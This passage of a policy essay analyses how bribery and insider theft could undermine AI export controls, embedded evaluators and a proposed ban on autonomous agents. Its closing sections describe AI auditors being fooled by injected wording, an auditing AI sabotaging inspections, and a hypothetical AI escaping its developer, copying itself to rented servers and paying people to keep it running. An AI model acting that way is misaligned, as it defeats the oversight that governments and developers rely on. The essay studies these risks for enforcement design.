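Compliance staff elsewhere seem to have done better. *Encrypted texts reveal how Nvidia chips and U.S. tech are being smuggled* (Gerut, 2026) describes charges against three men who allegedly ordered 750 servers for $170 million in October 2023, using buyers in Thailand as a front. About 600 of them contained restricted chips. One company's compliance controls blocked the purchase, and an attempt to order another 500 servers also failed. The company's loss of such a large sale is better evidence of honesty than a written policy.

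Supermicro had already pleaded guilty in 2006 to illegally exporting computer equipment to Iran through a distributor in Dubai. Its three penalties totalled about $455,000, and none of the three founders was charged. According to the sentencing memorandum, the fines were enough to deter other companies. Supermicro set up an export-control programme, but the programme evidently did not prevent the sales described in the new indictment.

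### Smugglers' sales and the cost of enforcement

The United States spent about $122 million on policing export controls in 2025. Several of the sums in these cases are larger.

| Item | Amount | Multiple of $122 million |
|---|---|---|
| Servers bought by Supermicro's Southeast Asian customer, 2024–2025 | $2.5 billion | 20 |
| Servers allegedly diverted from late April to mid-May 2025 | $510 million | 4.2 |
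| Servers in a California case, charged in October 2026 | $300 million | 2.5 |
| Chips in Operation Gatekeeper | $160 million | 1.3 |
| Penalties and forfeitures in the year to May 2026 | $420 million | 3.4 |
| Budget requested for the export-control bureau, fiscal 2027 | $450 million | 3.7 |

The California figure is an allegation from the Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). The first four rows show sales rather than profits, and most of the money paid for the chips. Even so, 1% of $510 million is $5.1 million, more than 40 years' pay for an inspector who earns $120,000.

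The government can collect large sums too. In February 2026 it fined Applied Materials $252 million for illegally shipping $126 million worth of chipmaking equipment to China through a Korean subsidiary. At a 20% profit margin, such sales would earn about $25 million, so a fine of that size should deter a company whenever the chance of detection is above 10%. Such fines work against a company with assets in the United States, but much less well against a front company that can close and leave nothing to seize.

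The requested budget would double the workforce devoted to export controls, according to Gerut, and would pay for 1,077 positions. More inspectors would probably catch more smugglers, but in the Supermicro case, the inspector who visited the warehouse allegedly had no way to tell working servers from replicas.

### Insiders who took AI secrets

Smugglers have to obtain and move physical goods, but a laboratory insider can copy files. The best-known AI prosecution is of Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google. In January 2026, a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

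According to the Justice Department's 2024 indictment, Ding began copying confidential files to a personal account in May 2022. The files described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models. A few weeks later, the head of a Chinese start-up offered him a post as chief technology officer for about $14,800 a month, plus a bonus and shares. In 2023 he founded his own AI company in China while still working for Google.

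Google did not notice the copying for more than a year. In December 2023 it found that Ding had uploaded files while he was in China, but he said he only wanted a record of his work and signed a statement that he had deleted them. He then resigned. When Google learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as the head of his own company, it checked his past network activity and found the earlier uploads. It also found that a colleague had been scanning Ding's badge at the office while he was away.

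Ding's lawyers argued that the files were not really secret because thousands of Google employees could open them. The jury disagreed, but a group that large very likely included at least one potential thief.

Anthony Levandowski left Google's self-driving car project in 2016 and started a truck company, which Uber soon agreed to buy for a reported $680 million. Google's sister company Waymo became suspicious after a supplier accidentally sent it a drawing of an Uber circuit board that looked like Waymo's. Levandowski pleaded guilty to stealing one trade secret, and in August 2020 a judge sentenced him to 18 months in prison. President Trump pardoned him in January 2021, before he had served any of the sentence.

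Xiaolang Zhang, an engineer on Apple's car project, told his manager in 2018 that he was leaving to work for a Chinese electric-car company. Apple's security staff then reviewed his downloads. He pleaded guilty in 2022 and was sentenced to 120 days.

These men expected better jobs or shares in a new company, and none of them took a cash bribe to ignore wrongdoing. An employer could hardly have paid enough to match Levandowski's prospects.

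All three also drew attention by joining or founding a competitor. An insider who sold files to a foreign intelligence service and stayed in his job would give his employer much less reason to check. The cases probably overrepresent careless thieves, just as court records overrepresent smugglers who had no bribed inspector to protect them. None of the three convictions was for taking the weights of a leading AI model, so they are weak evidence of how often insiders would sell weights if a ban made them more valuable.

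### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

An outside evaluator can look for violations that a company's own staff have a reason to hide. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six people from METR access similar to that of its employees. METR is a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous they might be. Anthropic compared the six to the examiners whom regulators station at large banks.

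Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four groups of "embedded assessors" in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

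METR has said in the past that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though it has accepted free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious reason to please the company. But access is valuable too, because an evaluator who loses it has much less to publish. The companies entered these arrangements voluntarily, so a company could presumably decline to renew one after a hostile report, whereas a bank cannot turn away a government examiner.

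The power to redact matters most when a finding is both embarrassing and confidential. Suppose an evaluator finds that a company has been running a system for longer than it admitted, and the only proof is in logs that also describe a new training method. The company would have a legitimate reason to remove the logs from the report, and readers would be left with an accusation and no evidence. A rule letting evaluators say how much was removed, and whether they agreed with the removal, would make abuse of the power to redact easier to spot.

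OpenAI's use of four groups may be less of an improvement over using one than it looks. If each group examines a different subject, nobody else checks a lenient evaluator's work.

### What happened to resident bank examiners

The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, has long assigned teams of examiners to the largest banks. The examiners spend months or years with the same bank, reading its internal documents and talking to its managers. They learn things an occasional visitor would miss, but several episodes at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York suggest that the arrangement can also make them deferential.

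In 2009 the New York Fed asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to find out why its supervisors had failed to see the financial crisis coming. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, which drew on interviews with New York Fed staff, described examiners who deferred to the banks, partly because they relied on them for information, and colleagues who were afraid to disagree with their superiors. Some of the staff spoke of capture, and one had seen it begin within weeks of starting the job. Nobody needed to bribe these examiners, because they wanted to stay on good terms with people they saw every day.

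Beim recommended hiring people willing to speak up. In late 2011 the New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra, a lawyer, and assigned her to Goldman Sachs. She concluded that the bank had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest. According to ProPublica's *Inside the New York Fed* (2014), her superiors pressed her to soften this finding, and the New York Fed dismissed her after seven months. She had secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings, in which some of her colleagues seem very reluctant to confront the bank.

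The New York Fed denied that it dismissed Segarra because of her finding. A judge threw out her lawsuit in 2014, ruling that the law she relied on did not cover her complaint, so no court decided who was right. The recordings are still better evidence than an account from memory, though she chose when to record and the recordings cover only one team at one bank.

A later case shows that officials can leak confidential information to former colleagues who have moved to industry. Goldman Sachs hired Rohit Bansal, a former New York Fed examiner, in 2014. He obtained confidential supervisory documents from a friend who still worked at the New York Fed, and both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour in 2015. Goldman paid $50 million to New York State's regulator and later $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve.

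Statistical evidence gives less reason to think that the prospect of industry jobs makes regulators lenient. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2014) studied American banks that federal and state examiners inspect in turn on a fixed schedule. The schedule determines which examiner comes next, so weak banks cannot simply choose the more lenient one. Federal examiners lowered a bank's rating about twice as often as state examiners. Agarwal and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to state examiners' concern for the local economy and to differences in resources, and found no support for the idea that state examiners were lenient because they hoped to work for the banks.

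The study covered visiting examiners at mostly smaller banks, so it does not measure the effect of permanent access. But it suggests a useful test for AI evaluators. If two organizations took turns examining the same company on a fixed schedule, a persistent difference in their findings would show that one was too lenient or too strict.

Unlike bank examiners, METR's staff can publish their findings. Bank examinations are confidential, so outsiders could not see until after the crisis that the New York Fed's examiners were being too deferential. But bank examiners can legally demand documents that a bank would rather withhold, while the six METR staff can only ask Anthropic for them and report any refusal, and cannot fine anyone.

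### Allowing H200 sales to China

In December 2025, on the day the Justice Department announced Operation Gatekeeper, President Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to China. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the sales would be limited to "approved customers". The Wire China pointed out that many of the chips in the Gatekeeper case were H200s, so a company can now ask for permission to do part of what Hsu pleaded guilty to doing without it.

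Trump said the government would receive 25% of the revenue. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration imposed the charge as an import tariff, which applies when the chips pass through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan. It had made a similar deal in August 2025 for 15% of the revenue from a weaker chip, the H20.

Trump defended the decision by saying that the sales would support American jobs and manufacturing and would have conditions to protect national security, and that Nvidia's newer and faster chips would remain off limits. His adviser David Sacks had argued that if American companies cannot sell to China, Chinese companies such as Huawei will take the market and use the income to catch up. The Commerce Department's rule in January required outside laboratories in the United States to test the chips before export, and limited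 the number sold to China to half the number sold at home.

Critics replied that computing power was one of the few things holding back Chinese AI developers and that the H200 was much better than anything Huawei could make in quantity. They also objected to the government's share of the revenue, because it gives the Treasury a reason to approve sales that the Commerce Department might otherwise refuse on security grounds. A 25% share of $10 billion in sales would bring in $2.5 billion, about 20 times what the United States spent on enforcing export controls in 2025. This reverses the incentive Becker and Stigler had in mind, since the state earns money when it permits a sale rather than when it catches an offender.

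Nvidia had lobbied openly against the restrictions, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump several times. In April 2025, NPR reported that the White House had dropped a plan to restrict the H20 after Huang attended a dinner at Trump's Florida club that cost guests $1 million each. But the government restricted the chip later that month and did not relent until July, so any benefit from the dinner was brief.

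There is no evidence that anyone bribed an official to change the rule. Whether the decision was capture in the wider sense depends on why the government made it. A government may lawfully conclude that a control does more harm than good, and that conclusion is not wrong just because Nvidia benefits from it. But a captured official would give the same public reasons, so those reasons alone are not enough to tell whether the decision was capture.

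The administration's other actions are some evidence against capture. It continued to prosecute smugglers, asked for a much larger enforcement budget, and in November 2026 announced the new licences for exports to Southeast Asia and Brazil, which Nvidia probably disliked. Members of Congress also kept pressing for tighter controls. After the smuggling charges in March 2026, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren said that she and the Republican senator Jim Banks wanted to freeze Nvidia's export licences, according to The Daily Signal. By then Nvidia had begun preparing to make H200s for Chinese customers.

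AI companies and investors also try to influence who writes the rules. Leading the Future, a political group whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million to support candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic said in February 2026 that it had given $20 million to Public First Action, which supports stricter regulation. All of this is legal, and the donors disclose at least part of it. A company that wants to weaken a control can therefore fund candidates instead of bribing inspectors, with no risk of prison. If the rule is relaxed, the change applies to every shipment, while a bribe may get only one through.

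## How far the comparison carries over to a ban on autonomous agents

No government has enforced a ban on AI agents, so nobody can measure how much bribery one would cause. The evidence comes from proposed treaties, which mostly concern training powerful AI models, and from analogy with other bans. An analogy can suggest where a bribe would be worth offering, but not how often people would take it.

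### What draft treaties do about dishonest enforcers

The most detailed proposal is the draft agreement on superintelligence that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. The agreement, led by the United States and China, would ban training any AI model with more than 10^24 calculations, slightly less than some leading models of 2025 needed. Training runs above a hundredth of that limit would need written approval from two inspectors at the site, one American and one Chinese.

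A company hiding forbidden work inside an approved run would have to corrupt or deceive two inspectors who answer to rival governments. That should be harder than corrupting two colleagues who share a boss. But a company with a legal project would also need both signatures, and each inspector could demand a bribe for his. Olken and Pande's account of officials who issue separate permits suggests that the company would pay more in total than if one inspector decided alone.

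None of the draft's fifteen articles mentions bribery. Its main protection against dishonest officials is that the United States and China distrust each other. The treaty's technical staff would have to pass everything they learn to both governments unfiltered, so a bribed official could not easily bury a finding. Both governments would also use their intelligence agencies to run their own checks. People who report violations would get anonymous channels, protection from retaliation, and asylum for themselves and their families.

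Other parts of the draft require more trust. Both the country under suspicion and the country that asked for the inspection must approve the team that inspects a suspected site. This keeps out inspectors whom either side considers hostile, but a government could also reject those known to be thorough. The United States and China must both agree to each such inspection, so either could block one on its own territory. A researcher's own government may oversee his interviews with inspectors, which would discourage him from accusing it of anything.

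*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six "layers" of checks, each meant to detect large violations on its own. The three technical layers are security features in the chips, devices that record data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work. Both sides would examine the design of the recording devices and take a random sample of them apart, so neither would have to trust the other's engineers. The technical layers still need a lot of research.

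The three layers that rely on people could start sooner, because a large violation is hard to keep secret when many people know about it. Baker and colleagues counted 85 core contributors in OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 and 712 in Google's on Gemini. Suppose each person involved in a violation has a 2% chance of reporting it, independently of the others. With 85 people, the chance that somebody reports it is 82%. If AI takes over most of the work and only ten people remain, the chance falls to 18%. Baker and colleagues expect automation to weaken this check, though they think the organization would still need some people to run it and maintain the data centres.

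They also propose that employees make regular visits of equal length to a building controlled by the inspectors, so that an employer cannot tell who has reported something. They suggest paying for information, but only after someone has independently confirmed it. That would reduce the temptation to frame innocent people, which was Polinsky and Shavell's worry about rewards. Scher and colleagues left payments out of their draft because governments might see them as paying citizens to betray their country.

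Baker and colleagues mention bribery as a way for secrets to leak. They describe a secure computer room where inspectors analyse a company's data while guards trusted by the company control the exits, and they note that someone could use bribes to get past these precautions. They accept this risk because companies already face the same risk in their own data centres. Bribing inspectors to report that a violator is complying would be a different problem.

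A year earlier, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) treated a rich and determined government as the main threat. They recommended holding interviews on neutral ground with guarantees of safety, and giving whistleblowers channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. These precautions assume that a researcher's own government may be the violator, whereas the 2025 draft would let that government oversee the interview.

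Distrust between rivals exposes a violation only if one of them wants it exposed. If the American and Chinese intelligence services both wanted to run forbidden agents, neither government would have much reason to complain, and other countries could not order an inspection without their support. According to Snyder and Durán Martínez, politicians in Mexico also had little to gain from exposing one another when a single party ruled the country.

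### An inspector who records an agent as a service

Suppose, using invented figures, that a large AI company takes in $17 billion a quarter. Much of that would go on chips and staff, so revenue overstates what the company could spend on bribes. Other AI services would also remain legal under an agent ban, so a violator would gain only what an agent earned beyond what a permitted service could. But if agents raised the company's revenue by 1%, they would bring in an extra $170 million a quarter.

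An inspector earns $120,000 a year. The company offers him $1.7 million, which is 1% of its gain from one quarter, to record its agents as services for a year. If his superiors catch him, he loses the bribe, plus future pay and a pension worth $1 million more than he could earn elsewhere. Under the wage-premium condition, he is better off refusing only if the chance of detection is at least 63%.

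That is high, but he would have to lie repeatedly, because an agent business needs time to make money. Suppose he visits every month and an independent team rechecks a random 10% of visits. Over a year, the team has a 72% chance of rechecking at least one of his twelve false reports, which is enough to deter him. If the team recognizes a disguised agent only half the time, his chance of being caught falls to 46%, and the bribe is worth taking.

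A recheck can expose a corrupt inspector only if the second inspector can tell an agent from a service. Rechecks work well for pollution because two people who test the same water should get similar readings. But two honest inspectors could disagree about whether a purchasing system that has run for six months is an agent, so a corrupt inspector could claim that he had made a reasonable judgment.

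Under the 2025 draft, one corrupt inspector might be enough to let a banned agent run. The draft's two-signature rule covers only the training of models, and the draft leaves the technical staff to decide how to check chips already in use. Governments could extend the rule to running systems, but that would take far more inspectors, because a data centre runs models all the time.

### A cloud provider that asks no questions

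A cloud provider can sell the use of its chips without seriously checking what the customer is doing with them. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a customer rents 1,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each. The rent comes to $17.5 million, and at a 30% margin the provider makes about $5.3 million. A $50 million fine would deter the provider if the chance of detection were above about 11%.

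Paying the provider's own staff to report violations could raise that chance. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10% to 30% of the fines they help bring about, and according to Baker and colleagues it awarded $600 million in 2023. At those rates, an employee who reported the provider would receive $5 million to $15 million, which is about as much as the provider made from the customer, or more.

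Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would keep watch as well as the provider. They would monitor declared data centres, which would have to house any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. But a customer who wants to run an agent may not need that many. Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that some of the best models could run on around ten chips, though leading models may need more now. The customer could also split an order for 1,000 chips into 63 accounts of no more than 16 each.

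He needs only one careless provider. If each of 20 providers has a 5% chance of asking no questions, independently of the others, there is a 64% chance that at least one will take his business. Competition between providers would also limit what he pays for their silence, perhaps to no more than the ordinary rent.

To make the check less dependent on the provider, Scher and Thiergart suggest a program that reads all of a model's inputs and outputs and reports only whether they are permitted. Such a program could miss most violations and still be useful. If it recognizes one forbidden request in 1,000, an agent that makes 5,000 of them has a 99% chance of setting it off at least once. This assumes that each request has an independent chance of being caught, but an agent that finds a way past the program can probably use it again. Someone also has to review the alarms, and that person could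 take a bribe to dismiss them.

### An insider who copies the weights

An employee who copies model weights can do all the damage in one act, without an accomplice at the laboratory. Scher and Thiergart put the version of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 405 billion learned numbers at about 812 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive. They also cite early research suggesting that a thief could compress a model to about one bit per number. This version would then take up about 51 gigabytes and would fit on a memory card.

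If an agent differs from a service only in the software around the model, thieves could build a banned agent from the weights of a legal service. Any laboratory with a strong model would therefore have something worth stealing, even if nobody there had ever worked on an agent.

Suppose a buyer offers $10 million to an employee who, if caught, would lose that money and another $5 million in shares and future pay. He is better off refusing if the chance of detection is at least 67%. Unlike the inspector, he doesn't have to repeat the offence every month, and Google took more than a year to notice what Linwei Ding had copied. Prison would add to his loss, but a buyer abroad might also offer him a new life there.

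The best protection is probably to make sure no single person can copy the file. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights in a few closely guarded data centres, with security that would hold even against the company or country that runs them. They also discuss limiting how much data can leave. At one megabit a second, the full Llama file would take 75 days to copy out, and the compressed one less than five. A laboratory could require three people from different organizations to approve any larger transfer. A buyer would then have to corrupt all three, rather than any one of perhaps fifty employees.

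The price of a stolen model depends on what models the buyer can get for free. A buyer who can wait has little reason to pay $10 million if he expects somebody to release an equally good model within a few months. If governments stopped companies from releasing strong models, stolen weights would become more valuable, much as better interception of drug flights made a Honduran congressman's ranches more valuable to traffickers.

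### Why an agent ban could be easier to enforce honestly

Bootleggers could build a still almost anywhere, but very few companies can make advanced AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors in them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Government inspectors could watch the few factories, record each new chip and follow it to a data centre. The Wickersham Commission hoped to supervise the few makers of industrial alcohol in much the same way.

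Large data centres are also hard to hide, because they need a lot of land and electricity. Scher and colleagues calculated how quickly data centres of different sizes could reach the draft's training limit and judged how easy each size would be to find.

| H100 chips | Time to reach the training limit | How easy to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
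| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | May be quite difficult |
| 16 | 2 years | Probably difficult |

Governments could afford to pay inspectors very well because there would be so few places to watch. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres in the world with a capacity of more than 10 megawatts, most of them not used mainly for AI. Four inspectors at each, earning $1 million a year apiece, would cost $2 billion a year, or about 3% of the annual revenue of the company in the inspector example. On that salary, the inspector who was offered $1.7 million would risk losing $8.8 million over ten years, and a 16% chance of detection would be enough to deter him. The Commission had considered high pay an impossible solution for Prohibition agents.

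Data centres can also keep records that make an old lie easier to discover. A Prohibition agent who ignored a still in 1925 left nothing to check a year later. If a data centre has to keep samples of its work, inspectors from another country can rerun them on their own computers and see whether the results match. A bribed inspector would therefore risk exposure at every later check. Baker and colleagues estimate that storing the data would add around 0.01% to the cost of running a model.

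Demand may also be weaker, since nobody is physically addicted to AI agents. Crack users will pay almost any price, which is partly why Flamini and colleagues chose to study the drug. A company that cannot run an agent can buy a service that does most of the same work, and if Drexler is right that agents offer no compelling value, it has little reason to pay a bribe. However, a company can want an advantage over its competitors as badly as an addict wants a drug, and it has far more money.

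Rival governments would also have a strong interest in catching each other. During Prohibition, by contrast, American drinking endangered nobody in British Columbia, from which bootleggers smuggled liquor into Seattle. If the American and Chinese governments both believed that a forbidden agent could threaten their security, each would have a reason to pay for informants and satellites to monitor the other, even if its own inspectors were corrupt.

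Finally, public concern about AI could help enforcement. Scher and colleagues mention a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence until it can be done safely. They argue that governments would probably adopt a treaty like theirs only if concern were widespread, in which case some people would probably be willing to report violations. This fits the Commission's impression that narcotics laws were easier to enforce than Prohibition because the public supported them. But support for a ban can fade, as it did under Prohibition, and signing a statement takes much less courage than reporting one's employer.

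### Why the comparison may understate the danger

Most of these advantages apply to training large new models. An agent ban would also have to stop people from running existing models, which may be harder than stopping the trade in alcohol was.

Customers drink the liquor they buy, so a bootlegger has to keep producing and transporting it, and he needs protection for as long as he stays in business. Stolen model weights are not used up, and the thief can copy them for other people at almost no cost. Each of those people needs only enough chips to run the model, and would still have a copy if the thief were arrested.

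Companies have also released many capable models for anyone to download. Scher and colleagues concede that nobody could stop people from using them. Their draft instead limits further training of these models, because that takes enough computing power for inspectors to notice. If people can turn a downloaded model into an agent without much further training, an agent ban could not rely on the same limit, and enforcement would fail even if nobody took a bribe.

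The methods that distinguish training a model from running one are little help in telling an agent from a service. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, so inspectors could hinder training by requiring slow connections between small groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart estimate that training can need more than a million times as much data exchange as answering users' requests. Running an agent and running a service both need little data exchange, so the same cables would serve for either. The inspector would have to look at what the system is doing and decide whether its goal is open-ended, which leaves him plenty of room to take bribes for a favorable decision.

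A government that violated the ban wouldn't need to bribe its own inspectors, because it could give them orders. The 2025 draft would allow foreign inspectors more limited access to sites that matter for national security. That may be necessary to get any military to accept the treaty, but a company would have good reason to seek the same status for its own data centre, and an official who could grant that status could take a bribe for it.

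Governments could also hide a lot of computing power. A data centre with 5,000 H100s needs about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, and Scher and Thiergart think this is probably too little to reveal the site. They expect several such sites could train a large model together over the internet. According to Scher and colleagues, smugglers have probably already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China, which would be enough for 20 to 200 sites of this size.

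How much these weaknesses matter depends on how many violations the ban can tolerate. Prohibition could reduce drinking even though millions of people broke the law. Scher and colleagues want to prevent superintelligence from being built even once, because they believe it would probably kill everyone. Suppose each of 500 sites independently has a 99.9% chance of getting through the year without a serious violation. The chance of at least one serious violation is still 39%. That would be an excellent result for a ban on ordinary business agents, which might do limited harm, but a terrible one if a single agent could cause a catastrophe.

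Unlike alcohol, an AI agent with access to money could in principle also pay for help, by renting computers under a false name or bribing an employee to leave it running. This is conjecture, and none of the three treaty proposals documents a case. Scher and Thiergart come closest, with a hypothetical scenario in which an AI system escapes its developer and copies itself to rented servers. If that happened, a cloud provider could be taking the agent's money without knowing that no person was behind the account. Checking customers' identities would then matter more than threatening them with prison.

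### Automated inspectors

Governments might try to avoid corrupt inspectors by using software. Baker and colleagues consider fixed tests, which follow rules that engineers write in advance, and AI auditors, which could follow up on what they find as a human auditor would. An AI auditor needs no salary and has no family for a gang to threaten. Its operators can also erase its memory after each inspection, which may persuade a company to let it read files that no foreign inspector would be allowed to see.

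But somebody has to build the inspection program, update it and supply its data, and a briber can approach those people instead. Suppose human inspectors at 500 sites each have a 5% chance of being corrupt. On average, 25 sites would have a corrupt inspector. If one program inspects all 500 sites and there is a 5% chance that somebody has tampered with it, the average is the same, but either every site is affected or none is. An engineer who could tamper with the program would therefore be worth far more to a briber than any single inspector.

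Publishing the program would let outsiders look for hidden faults, but would also help violators find ways around the tests. Baker and colleagues suggest publishing some details and keeping others secret. The people who know the secret details could then sell them, just as corrupt officers in Chicago could warn Capone's gang of a raid.

A violator may not need to corrupt anyone if he can fool the AI auditor. Clever wording sometimes gets AI models to do what they should refuse to do, and a company under inspection could put such wording into the files the auditor reads. Scher and Thiergart say that AI systems would have to resist this better before anyone could rely on them for inspections. They also warn that a system with goals of its own might sabotage the inspections it was supposed to carry out. A government that wants to restrict autonomous agents would have particular reason to worry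 about this, since an auditor that investigates on its own for weeks may itself be close to what the ban forbids.

Developers could also train the inspected systems to refuse to help with violations, or to report them. An operator could remove this behaviour with further training, but Baker and colleagues point out that whoever did that training could become a whistleblower.

The two-signature rule could also apply to software. The United States and China could each build an auditing program, and a site would pass only if both programs approved it. A briber would then have to tamper with two programs made by rival governments. But the programs would sometimes disagree about an honest site, and a person would have to decide which was right.
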